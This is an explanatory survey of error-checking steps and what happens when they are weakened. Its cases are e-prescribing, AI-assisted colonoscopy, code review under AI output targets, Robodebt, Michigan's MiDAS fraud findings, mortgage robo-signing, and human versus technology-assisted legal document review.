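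The list does not show that the system did more harm than good, because this study did not count errors before and after, and paper has its own hazards. It does suggest where a human copier could have helped, since someone who copied every order onto one sheet would have seen two orders for the same drug close together. They might not have said anything, though, as the Boston secretaries who did this work intercepted almost no errors.

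The people who still handle the order afterwards find many of the new mistakes. Kinlay, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time*, interviewed 25 staff at three Sydney hospitals about errors that the computer system had made possible. Most said that pharmacists reviewing prescriptions and nurses preparing to give a drug were the first to notice them. Some added that this was hard for nurses, who had to work out what the doctor meant from what the system recorded.

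The specialists who maintained the software depended on these reports. One told the interviewers that nothing in the system could alert them to such errors. After reports came in, the hospitals made changes such as adding a warning for doctors who prescribed a second blood thinner. But people probably report only a small part of what goes wrong. Kinlay and colleagues cite research at two hospitals that found 493 system-related errors, only 13% of which staff had already detected.

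### When nurses type and doctors countersign

*Physician Order Entry Or Nurse Order Entry?* (Kazemi, Fors and colleagues, 2010) compares two ways of entering doctors' orders into a computer on a ward for newborns in Hamadan, Iran. In the winter of 2007–08, junior doctors typed the orders, and nurses verified and countersigned them. The doctors found the typing too slow, so the following summer they wrote orders by hand, nurses typed them, and the doctors countersigned. The comparison covered errors in the dose or frequency of antibiotics and anticonvulsants over two months of each arrangement. In both periods, the software warned the doctor when it detected an apparent error in dose or frequency.

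| | Doctors typed, nurses countersigned | Nurses typed, doctors countersigned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drugs ordered | 2,357 | 2,297 |
| Errors | 419 (17.8%) | 372 (16.2%) |
| Corrected after a warning from the software | 106 (4.5%) | 186 (8.1%) |
| Caught later by staff | 12 (0.5%) | 11 (0.5%) |
| Reached the patient | 301 (12.8%) | 175 (7.6%) |

The share of orders with an error that reached the patient was 40% lower when nurses typed, but probably not because they caught mistakes as they typed. Staff caught only about a dozen errors after the prescribing stage in each period. If nurses had been querying orders before typing them, the total number of errors should have fallen noticeably, but it fell only slightly.

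The main difference was that doctors followed 44% of the software's warnings when they typed the orders and 68% when they countersigned them. The extra corrections account for about 70% of the improvement.

Kazemi and colleagues changed both who typed the orders and when the warnings appeared. In the first period, a warning interrupted a doctor who was still entering a list of orders. In the second, it appeared when the doctor had only to check the order and sign it. The better timing might have produced most of the benefit even without a nurse. Researchers could test this by having doctors type their own orders and showing the warnings only on a final confirmation screen.

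The nurse's typing may also have helped because the doctor saw the order again after a break and could reconsider it, as with a transcribed report. Other explanations are unrelated to the sequence of steps. The doctors had helped design the new arrangement, may have come to trust the software over the months, and knew that a bad result could mean going back to typing.

The first arrangement also included a designed check, in which nurses had to verify every order that a doctor typed. Staff still caught at most 12 (about 4%) of the 313 errors that the warnings had not already corrected. This may be partly because the hospital wanted nurses to look mainly for typing errors, wrong drugs and obviously wrong doses of drugs that the software did not cover. Nurses may reasonably have left antibiotic doses to the software and the doctor.

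Having another person type the orders also created some errors. In 22 cases in the second period, the electronic order and the handwritten one did not match, typically because a doctor had accepted a warning but nobody had properly updated the paper order. Overdoses were about as common as before, but less extreme. In the second period, 5 of 67 were at least double the correct dose, compared with 16 of 65 in the first.

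### Colonoscopy with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. The doctor still looks for adenomas, so the hospital adds a check without removing one. But doctors may become worse at finding adenomas when the AI is off.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

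| | Examinations | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the clinics had AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

These percentages differ from detection rates in planted-error experiments because nobody knows how many of the patients had an adenoma. The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% could mean that doctors missed more adenomas or that fewer patients had one.

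A randomised trial of the same device had found that it increased adenoma detection by about 20%, which would raise 28.4% to about 34%. With the AI on, the clinics found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations (last row of the table). Either the doctors had become worse at finding adenomas, even with the AI's help, or the patients had changed.

There is good reason to suspect that a change in the patients contributed to the difference between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the clinics room to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have been at lower risk, or the doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking.

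The decline remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but the adjustment could do little to account for why patients had come, since the reason was unknown for 37% of them. The clinic with the highest initial rate had the largest fall, from 39.7% to about 28%. We would expect this if its high initial rate was partly luck (regression to the mean). But luck at one or two clinics would not explain why the rate fell at all four. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed.

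If the doctors did get worse, some trials of AI could miss it, because a randomised trial that begins after doctors have started using AI cannot detect harm that affects both of its groups. Here, the comparison with the earlier period suggests that both groups may have been worse off than before. Without that comparison, the later figures of 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without might be read as showing that AI helps. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that undetected harm of this kind may have exaggerated the benefits in earlier trials.

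The journal published several letters in reply. In a letter with the same title as the original paper, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may have shifted their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the job. They thought this was safe as long as hospitals preserve enough of doctors' skill at working without AI, and proposed regular practice with the AI off and separate records of performance with and without it. The Polish team replied that its study was hypothesis-generating and asked for proper trials. *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for direct evidence that clinicians perform worse without AI after working with it, and found only the Polish study.

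A later study found no lasting decline in the share of colonoscopies in which doctors detected a polyp at least 5 mm across. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again.

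| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After the AI was removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, and neither they nor the experienced doctors did significantly worse afterwards. But the Norwegian study can't rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, its data are compatible with a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp. The Polish estimate was a fall of 31% (plausible range 11% to 47%), so the two results overlap. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps under 5 mm, which are easy to miss.

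Another difference between the studies is that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may disappear after the AI is gone. Another experiment found that doctors' eyes moved over less of the screen when AI was helping. A habit of waiting for the AI could carry over to days without it and fade after a few months of unaided work. That would be more a problem of attention than of lost skill, though Gan and Gan point out that the Polish study's design can't separate the two.

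The Polish situation is more relevant to a hospital worried about a sudden breakdown, because its doctors will have been using the AI until just before it fails. The Norwegian results are more useful to a hospital that is considering giving up the AI.

Results for people still in training are more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors also did slightly better after the AI was removed than before it was introduced, but they had up to two years' more practice by then, and the difference was not significant after adjustment.

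### Code review when output doubles

Software companies normally have a second developer read a proposed code change before it goes into the product. This review is a planned error check, though it also teaches the reviewer how the code works. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its developers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of changes that went into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

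| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposed changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that software reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The whole company produced 3.1 times as many changes as before, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61. If people had kept reading everything they used to read, each reviewer would have had roughly 3.5 times as many lines to read.

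People did more reviewing in total, which the percentages do not show. For every 100 changes before the target, there were 310 afterwards. The number that received a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many without comment as before. A reviewer can approve a change without comment after reading it carefully and finding nothing wrong, but reviewers probably did not have time to read twice as many changes with the same care.

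Part of the decline in human review was deliberate rather than a result of overload, because late in the period the company began to let AI review and approve some changes automatically. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as the others. The AI-labelled changes received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance.

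Despite all this, the share of changes that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier one) fell slightly. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. We would also see this if the missing reviews had seldom prevented serious faults, or if the automated reviewers were catching them instead.

But a revert happens only when somebody notices a fault, traces it to a change and decides to undo that change. Suppose reviewers' comments used to prevent two faults in every 100 changes, and one fault in ten leads to a revert. Losing all those comments would add only one revert for every 500 changes, which would be hard to see in a company's records. Weaker review can also reduce reverts while increasing faults, because people who have not read the code are less likely to notice that it is wrong.

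Developers often repair a fault by writing new code instead of undoing the old. He and colleagues estimate that a given developer's bug fixes grew 2.6-fold while all their changes grew 1.8-fold. They could not tell whether the extra fixes addressed old faults or faults in the new AI-written code. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature, which is mildly reassuring.

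Some damage also takes longer to appear. The share of AI-written changes rose most steeply after November 2025, so many of them had been in use for less than six months when the data ended. A security hole can go unnoticed for longer than that, and code that is hard to maintain may never cause a revert. If the share of bad changes stays constant while the total number of changes grows, the company and its customers also have more bad changes to deal with.

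The decline in human review may not be typical, since this company had set a public target and did not limit spending on AI tools. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects run by 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where developers share code. People continued to review about 80% of changes with no detectable AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with detectable AI use, but this gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor. A few very productive people therefore seem to account for the gap.

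The review rate was lowest for a group the paper calls fleet operators, apparently people who run many AI agents at once. Their rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. So their changes were already getting less review than other people's before such agents were in use, and only the further drop could be due to AI.

### What overloaded reviewers describe

Approval records cannot show what a reviewer was doing at the time. In their 2026 comment piece *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, Tate and Yang describe the same pressure in other office work. They draw on an industry panel they held for business students in New Zealand, so their evidence is a few people's accounts rather than systematic interviews.

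In those accounts, somebody with little knowledge of a subject can use AI to produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which an expert then spends hours correcting and rewriting. The writer used to do about 80% of the work on a document and the reviewer 20%, and now those shares are reversed. These are rough estimates, but they help explain why a company can double its output without noticing that it needs more reviewers. The employer may measure only the time the writer saves, and not the time the reviewer loses.

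Reviewers who cannot keep up sometimes "let it go", which fits the rise in silent approvals at the software company. Tate and Yang also report burnout and high turnover among these experts, and warn that employers may replace them with junior staff who trust AI more and sign off faster. In the mammogram experiment, the least experienced radiologists were the most likely to follow wrong advice from a machine. Employers that make this substitution could shorten their review queues but let more errors through.

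## Official inquiries into unchecked decisions and documents

A company's records seldom show who weakened a review or who objected, even when they show that reviewers approved more work with fewer comments. Official inquiries can often find out, because many can demand internal emails and question people under oath. Inquiries in Australia and the United States have examined two schemes in which software took over decisions that need investigation, and one practice in which employees signed documents without checking them.

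### Robodebt in Australia

Australian income support, which includes unemployment benefit, depends on what a person earns each fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which made the payments through its Centrelink programme, compared the earnings recipients declared with those employers reported to the tax office. The acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Glenn (2017), reported in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* that this produced about 300,000 mismatches a year. Compliance officers investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most serious.

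*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reprints the overview of a Royal Commission's report, describes how the officers checked the file, asked the recipient to explain the mismatch and, if that did not settle it, required the employer to provide more detailed pay records. Their task was to recover overpaid money, but in doing it they also cleared people who owed nothing. By Glenn's figures, about 20% of investigations, or roughly 4,000 a year, ended without a debt.

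In 2015 the department began replacing these investigations with a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Software sent letters to recipients, who had to explain the mismatch online, and the department stopped asking employers for records. If a recipient did not reply, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread the income evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year. It then calculated a debt and could add a 10% penalty. In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, roughly the number of files its officers used to investigate in a year.

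Suppose that someone earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then loses the job and claims benefit from January to June. Australia's tax year starts in July, so the employer reports $26,000 for the year. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that the benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above $100. (These are invented figures, not real rates.)

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
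| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit received | None claimed | $500 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | $50 |

The recipient truthfully reported earning nothing from January to June, and owes nothing. Averaging makes each of those 13 fortnights appear to include $1,000 of earnings and a $450 overpayment. The resulting debt is $5,850, or $6,435 with the penalty. Averaging also lowers the recorded earnings for the months in work, but the recipient claimed no benefit then, so this does not reduce the debt.

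An officer who asked for the payslips would have seen that the job ended in December. The software would also have got this case right if the employer had given the job's dates, because it would have averaged the income over just July to December. But employers only had to give the tax year.

Glenn found that averaging worked in some people's favour, but the department had early signs of trouble. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes a trial calculation from 2014 in which averaging produced a debt in 94% of cases. Officers had found debts in about 80% of theirs, even though they had picked the most suspicious files. In another calculation, averaging made debts 13% larger overall. The errors could have been much larger for people with irregular work, since averaging would have made little difference to people with steady earnings.

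The scheme relied on recipients to correct the averages, but only about 40% of them got in touch in the 2015 pilots. Some letters went to old addresses, and the department left its compliance team's phone number off the letters to make people respond online. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

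Glenn pointed out that about 20% of cases still ended without a debt after the recipient made contact, the same share as before, and was satisfied that the debts were accurate on the information available. Neither point is very reassuring. The earlier 20% came from the most suspicious files, so the share should have risen when the scheme also pursued less suspicious ones. The available information was also worse, because the department no longer asked employers for it.

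### Warnings that did not stop the scheme

Several people noticed that averaged income could not prove a debt under the law, which required actual fortnightly earnings. The Royal Commission traced what happened to their warnings:

| Date | Who objected to averaging | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2014 | Policy staff and lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy | The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and said that no new law was needed |
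| While the scheme ran | Members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals | The Department of Human Services corrected those cases and went on averaging in others |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm, in draft advice | Nobody finalised the advice or acted on it |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors | The department tried to end the court case by recalculating the debt, but also sought advice from the Solicitor-General |
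| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General | Two months later, the government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone |

These people detected the error. They had read the material and knew enough to see what was wrong, but most lacked the power to stop the work, which was the remaining condition for an effective check. The tribunal could cancel only the debt it was reviewing. Because it did not publish its first-level decisions, other people with the same kind of debt were unlikely to hear about them.

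The Ombudsman's investigation of Robodebt probably prolonged the scheme. Ministers cited the resulting report as proof that the scheme was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official had intentionally misled the investigation.

Cabinet approval was not much of a check either. An early draft of the proposal included a checklist stating that someone had assessed the legal risk and that the scheme needed no legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence that anyone had consulted the department's lawyers about the draft or checklist. Ministers treated the department heads' signatures on the final proposal as a guarantee. The Cabinet committee worked mainly from summaries because the social services portfolio alone had submitted 51 proposals.

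The two commissions disagreed about how far ministers should have checked beyond those signatures. The Royal Commission criticised Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015, for not asking why the legal advice had apparently changed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought he could reasonably rely on the departments' assurances, and found no corrupt conduct by him. On either view, several layers of sign-off added little protection, because each person relied on the one before.

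The problem became public in December 2016, when newspapers and social media carried many accounts of people whose debts were demonstrably wrong. The government kept averaging for almost three more years, until two recipients took their cases to the Federal Court. It eventually agreed to repay $746 million to about 381,000 people. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission's conclusion that the scheme's early automation, "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did".

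The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, a body to audit them, and better ways for frontline staff to report problems. An opinion article in The New Daily (April 2026) complained that the framework was still missing. It also described a new system for assessing disability support in which staff enter the data but cannot override the result. Someone reviewing a disputed decision can only order a new assessment and have the system decide again.

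### Michigan's computer-made fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide many fraud cases without any staff involvement. The state wanted to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). MiDAS issued fraud findings when reported earnings, hours or other details did not match. A mismatch may show that a claimant received too much money, but fraud also requires intent, which pay records rarely reveal. Someone normally has to ask for an explanation to judge intent.

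In August 2015, the agency gave these decisions to trained staff and had them contact the claimant or employer if they needed more information. The Guardian reports that the state also reviewed 22,427 of the computer's findings. Michigan Public's *State review* reports that the state found 93% of them wrong.

A larger review followed, which also covered cases that the computer had started and then passed to an investigator. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

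| Who made the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had received too much money but had not intended fraud. In others, an employer had reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency later found that the claimant had not earned them in the weeks of the claim. This is much the same mistake as in the Australian example.

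Investigators may have caught far more or far fewer than half of the false accusations. The review covered only cases that ended in a penalty, so it left out anyone an investigator had cleared. For example, if the computer accused 100 people, 85 of them wrongly, and investigators cleared 73 of those 85, then 12 wrongly accused people would remain alongside the 15 who did commit fraud. About 44% of the remaining accusations would be false, even though investigators had caught 86% of the false ones.

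Alternatively, the investigators may have received stronger cases. If 56 of every 100 people referred to them had committed fraud, they could have cleared nobody and still produced the 44%. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well the investigators caught errors. To find out, the agency would have to count the people they cleared.

The division into two groups is also uncertain. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) put more than 20,000 cases in the computer-only group and about 28,000 in the group with some staff involvement. Three months later, the computer-only group had doubled and the other had shrunk. Perhaps the agency had decided not to count very slight staff involvement.

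Michigan claimants accused of unemployment fraud could appeal, and those who did usually won. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that, according to the state auditor, only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding. But appeals achieved little overall because they settled only about 5,000 cases from this period, or 7%, while nearly 63,000 went unchallenged. One reason was that in 2014 the agency failed to notify accused people properly, so they could not appeal in time.

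The agency's decisions in general were not very reliable. In the year to September 2016, judges changed 41% of the decisions appealed to them, in fraud cases and others. That figure is a poor guide to how often the agency was wrong, because people are more likely to appeal decisions that look mistaken and often bring new facts to the hearing.

As in Australia, the agency acted only under pressure from outside. Claimants sued, and Sander Levin, a member of Congress, pressed for a review of every case. The agency refunded more than $20 million after the reviews, and the state later agreed to a $20 million settlement with people it had wrongly accused.

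### Affidavits that nobody read

In many US states, a mortgage company must go to court to take a borrower's home. The servicer, the company that collects the payments, submits an affidavit in which an employee swears to facts such as the amount owed. The employee is supposed to know these facts are true, so the affidavit should ensure that someone has checked the claim against the borrower's account.

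In 2010 it emerged from depositions (sworn testimony taken before a trial) that many employees had been signing affidavits without checking the facts in them, a practice known as robo-signing. The Congressional Research Service's *“Robo-Signing” and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes* describes how the testimony led several large mortgage servicers to halt foreclosure sales while they reviewed their procedures.

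Federal bank regulators then examined 14 servicers that handled more than two-thirds of American mortgages. The Federal Reserve, OCC and OTS's *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011) reports that signers often had not personally checked the documents or did not know enough about what they were swearing to. Some documents recorded an oath that nobody had administered. The servicers had too few staff for the rising number of foreclosures. All 14 also had weak quality control and internal auditing, which failed to expose the unread affidavits.

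Unlike Robodebt and MiDAS, robo-signing kept employees in the process. It may also have been harder to notice from outside, because a judge who received a sworn statement had good reason to believe that someone had checked it. The Michigan agency that used MiDAS at least knew that no employee had decided the computer-only cases.

The regulators examined about 2,800 foreclosure files and found far fewer serious errors than the Michigan reviews had. The borrowers were seriously behind on their payments, and the servicers had the documents they needed to foreclose. Fees sometimes differed from the servicers' internal records, but these errors were not widespread, and the fees were too low as often as too high. A limited number of foreclosures should not have gone ahead, for instance because the borrower had just filed for bankruptcy or was making payments under a trial agreement. An employee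 who looked at the account before signing might well have caught some of these.

Most of the files therefore seem to have contained little for a careful signer to correct. But the results may be too favourable, because the examiners did not review each loan's full payment history. If a servicer had credited a payment to the wrong account, a signer and an examiner who both relied on its records would probably have missed the mistake. The regulators said they could not estimate how many foreclosures were wrong and ordered a larger review. With 2.4 million mortgages in foreclosure at the end of 2010, an error rate of 1% would have affected 24,000 households.

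Evidence about the signing itself came mainly from the servicers' own assessments and interviews with their staff. Bank of America announced in October 2010 that its review had found no problems, but that it would still resubmit 102,000 affidavits. The federal housing department's Office of Inspector General (HUD OIG) says the bank limited the office's access to employees and information.

### Bad rules or missing investigators

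Some people think these failures should not be blamed on automation. Anton van den Hengel, director of the Centre for Augmented Reasoning, argued in the Centre's *Robodebt Needed More AI, Not Less* (2023) that Robodebt involved no AI, only human decisions "applied at scale". On this view, officials chose an unlawful rule and the software merely applied it.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission blamed a rushed timetable, unreasonable pressure from a senior official and a compliance branch that knew very little about social security law. Michigan had a financial incentive to find fraud. Michigan Public reports that a state fund for penalties and interest grew from about $3 million in 2011 to $155 million, and that legislators used $10 million of it to help balance the budget.

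Income averaging did much less damage when officers investigated first. The Australian government had used it for more than 30 years, apparently with few complaints. Officers looked for better evidence first and used averaging only as a last resort. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that they used it "relatively seldom". The lack of complaints is weak evidence, since some people may have paid false debts without realising it. Even so, 20,000 careful investigations a year could not have produced false debts on anything like the scale of Robodebt.

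However, keeping the officers would not have been enough. For a year from July 2015, before the online system was ready, staff applied the new approach by hand to 100,000 mismatches, and could raise a debt from the employer's figures alone if a recipient did not respond. The protection had come from asking employers for better records, which software could presumably have done too.

The old process was also slow, which accidentally limited the damage. At 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed about 43 years to work through the 866,857 mismatches that the department first planned to pursue, and complaints would have arrived long before they finished. When the rule is sound, however, working this slowly delays correct decisions by years.

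Bad rules and political pressure therefore produced the many wrong decisions, and so many of them reached people because the investigations were missing. Restoring the investigations would not remove the pressure, and a government that badly wants the savings could remove the investigators again. Terry Carney, a law professor whose criticism of averaging had influenced one of the tribunal rulings, makes a similar point in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*. He argues that the reforms that followed Robodebt protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes.

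### What inquiries leave out

Governments order inquiries into failures, so these three cases cannot show how often removing a clerical step causes harm. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter by a Senate committee, lists greater efficiency, accuracy and consistency among the potential benefits of automation. Some agencies have presumably achieved these benefits without attracting attention.

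Inquiries are also more likely to follow errors that hurt identifiable people. People have more reason to complain about a false debt than about receiving too much benefit. The old Australian process left about 280,000 mismatches a year unexamined, and there was no public outcry about them. Some were probably real overpayments, although the Royal Commission thought the 20,000 files that officers did review had probably yielded most of the money.

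## Human and machine document review in legal discovery

Researchers have been testing lawyers' reading of documents before a trial, and substitutes for it, since the 1980s. By contrast, the inquiries into Robodebt and robo-signing began after the damage, and nobody had measured how many errors the human step used to catch. In discovery, each side must hand over the documents that are relevant to the other side's requests, except for privileged communications with its lawyers. Traditionally, lawyers found the relevant documents by reading everything. But the side doing the search gains little from finding documents that hurt its case, and its opponent cannot see what it missed, so the opponent has good reason to demand proof that the search worked.

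*Recall* is the share of the relevant documents that a search finds, and *precision* is the share of the selected documents that are relevant. If 100 of 1,000 documents are relevant and a reviewer selects 120, of which 60 are relevant, recall is 60% and precision is 50%. Recall is the detection rate, with relevant documents in place of errors, and low precision means many false alarms.

Low recall usually has worse consequences than low precision for the side doing the search. Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot note in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (2010) that a judge may tell the jury it can assume that missing documents would have hurt the side that failed to produce them. Low precision mostly costs money, because people have to read more irrelevant documents.

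### What lawyers thought they had found

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested a computer search of about 40,000 documents (350,000 pages) in a real lawsuit. Two defence lawyers wrote requests for information, and two paralegals turned these into keyword searches. The lawyers read the results and could ask for as many further searches as they liked. They had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents on each point, and a search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that the results were good enough.

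To find out what the searches had missed, Blair and Maron sampled parts of the remaining files that seemed likely to contain relevant documents. They asked the lawyers to judge the sampled documents without telling them where the documents came from. Across 40 requests, precision averaged 79% and recall averaged 20%. The recall figure is a maximum, because the parts they did not sample may have contained more relevant documents.

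The lawyers misjudged recall because they saw only the documents that the searches had retrieved. Four out of five of those were relevant, so the lawyers could judge precision, but they couldn't tell how many relevant documents were missing. The searches failed mainly because nobody could guess the words that people had used. For example, those who might be to blame for an accident called it an "unfortunate situation". Blair and Maron spent a 40-hour week tracing one piece of equipment that different writers had called "wire warp", the "Roman circle method" and the "air truck", and stopped only because they ran out of time.

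Blair and Maron's experiment tested keyword searching, so it does not show that lawyers read badly. The lawyers' judgments were almost perfectly consistent when they were given some of the same documents again. Someone reading every page would at least have seen the documents about the "unfortunate situation". The experiment does show that experienced lawyers who knew their case well could be very wrong about how complete a search was.

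### How far human reviewers agree

Reading every page has its own problems, as Roitblat and colleagues found when they studied one of the largest reviews of its time. The US Justice Department had asked for documents about Verizon's purchase of MCI, a rival telephone company. In about four months, 225 lawyers reviewed 1.6 million items, working 16 hours a day, seven days a week. The review cost $13.6 million, or about $8.50 per document.

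About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers re-reviewed the same random sample of 5,000 of these documents without knowing the original decisions. Team A agreed with the original review on 76% of the documents and Team B on 72%. The teams agreed with each other on 70%.

These percentages overstate how well the reviewers agreed, because the original lawyers had marked only about 10% of the sample as relevant. A team that rejected every document without reading any would have agreed with them about 90% of the time. If Team A had picked the same number of documents at random, it would have agreed about 71% of the time. A more useful measure is *overlap*, the number of documents that both reviewers select divided by the number that at least one of them selects. Between them, the original lawyers and Team A selected 1,459 documents. Both selected 238 of these, so the overlap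 was 16%.

A senior Verizon lawyer, who was also one of the study's authors, then settled the 1,487 cases on which the two new teams disagreed. The result depends heavily on whose decisions we treat as correct:

| Review | Recall if the original review was right | Recall if the later review was right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original 225 lawyers | 100% by definition | 23% |
| Team A | 49% | 77% |
| Team B | 54% | 84% |

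The last column favours the two teams because it counts any decision they agreed on as correct. They also seem to have understood the Justice Department's request more broadly, since they marked 24% and 29% of the sample as relevant. The 23% therefore does not prove that the original lawyers missed three-quarters of what they should have found. Some of the disagreement probably came from tired reviewers overlooking things, and some from reasonable reviewers judging relevance differently. Still, a client who paid $13.6 million for a careful review might have expected a second careful review to agree with it more closely.

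Barnett and Godjevac, two consultants at a software company, also found low agreement among teams of human reviewers, although lawyers typically judge computer review against human review.

Roitblat and colleagues also had two commercial computer systems classify the documents. Judged against the original lawyers' review, the systems' recall was 46% and 53%, about the same as the new human teams', and their precision was somewhat better (27% and 29%, against 20% and 18% for the teams). One of the systems had used the new teams' decisions, so it was not fully independent of them.

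### People against technology-assisted review

In *technology-assisted review*, people judge some of the documents and software uses their decisions to classify or rank the rest. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) compared this method with ordinary human review. It used results from a 2009 exercise run by a US government standards agency, in which teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from the bankrupt energy company Enron. Law students or professional reviewers had judged a sample of the same documents, and a senior lawyer made the final decision on any judgment that a competing team appealed.

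| Subject of the request | Recall, with technology | Recall, people alone | Precision, with technology | Precision, people alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prepaid commodity deals | 78% | 76% | 91% | 5% |
| Transactions under one accounting rule | 67% | 80% | 88% | 27% |
| Financial forecasts | 87% | 25% | 69% | 13% |
| Destruction of documents | 76% | 37% | 84% | 26% |
| Football and gambling | 76% | 79% | 91% | 89% |
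| Average | 77% | 59% | 85% | 32% |

The difference in average precision is far too large to be due to chance. The difference in average recall is not statistically significant, and on two of the five requests people working alone found slightly more of the relevant documents.

Grossman and Cormack also looked at 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had rejected. They judged that 65% of the rejections were plain mistakes, 31% came from misunderstanding the instructions, and only 4% were open to argument. One reviewer rejected an email as irrelevant to the destruction of documents even though its writer said "I'll be shredding 'till 11am". Reviewers who can miss something so obvious when they are looking for it are unlikely to reliably catch subtler problems that nobody has asked them to look for.

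Cormack had an interest in the result, since his team at the University of Waterloo carried out four of the five technology-assisted reviews. He and Grossman also picked the two of the eleven competing teams that they expected to do best, so the comparison shows what good technology-assisted review can do rather than what a typical law firm would get. Only the teams could appeal a judgment, and it seems nobody argued the human reviewers' side. But the human reviewers had more detailed instructions than the teams and a sample with more relevant documents in it, which should have made their job easier.

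The winning method still used a lot of human reading. At Waterloo, a person looked at every document before the team submitted it. The software chose which documents people read, an average of about 2% of the collection across the five reviews. People may pay better attention when they read a promising 2% than when they have to read everything, most of it irrelevant.

### Language models as reviewers

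Lawyers direct a team of reviewers with a written protocol, which explains what counts as relevant and can run to dozens of pages. *Beyond the Bar*, a preprint published by the software company Relativity, likens this protocol to the instructions people give a language model and describes the first use of such a protocol to direct GPT-4 in a live legal matter.

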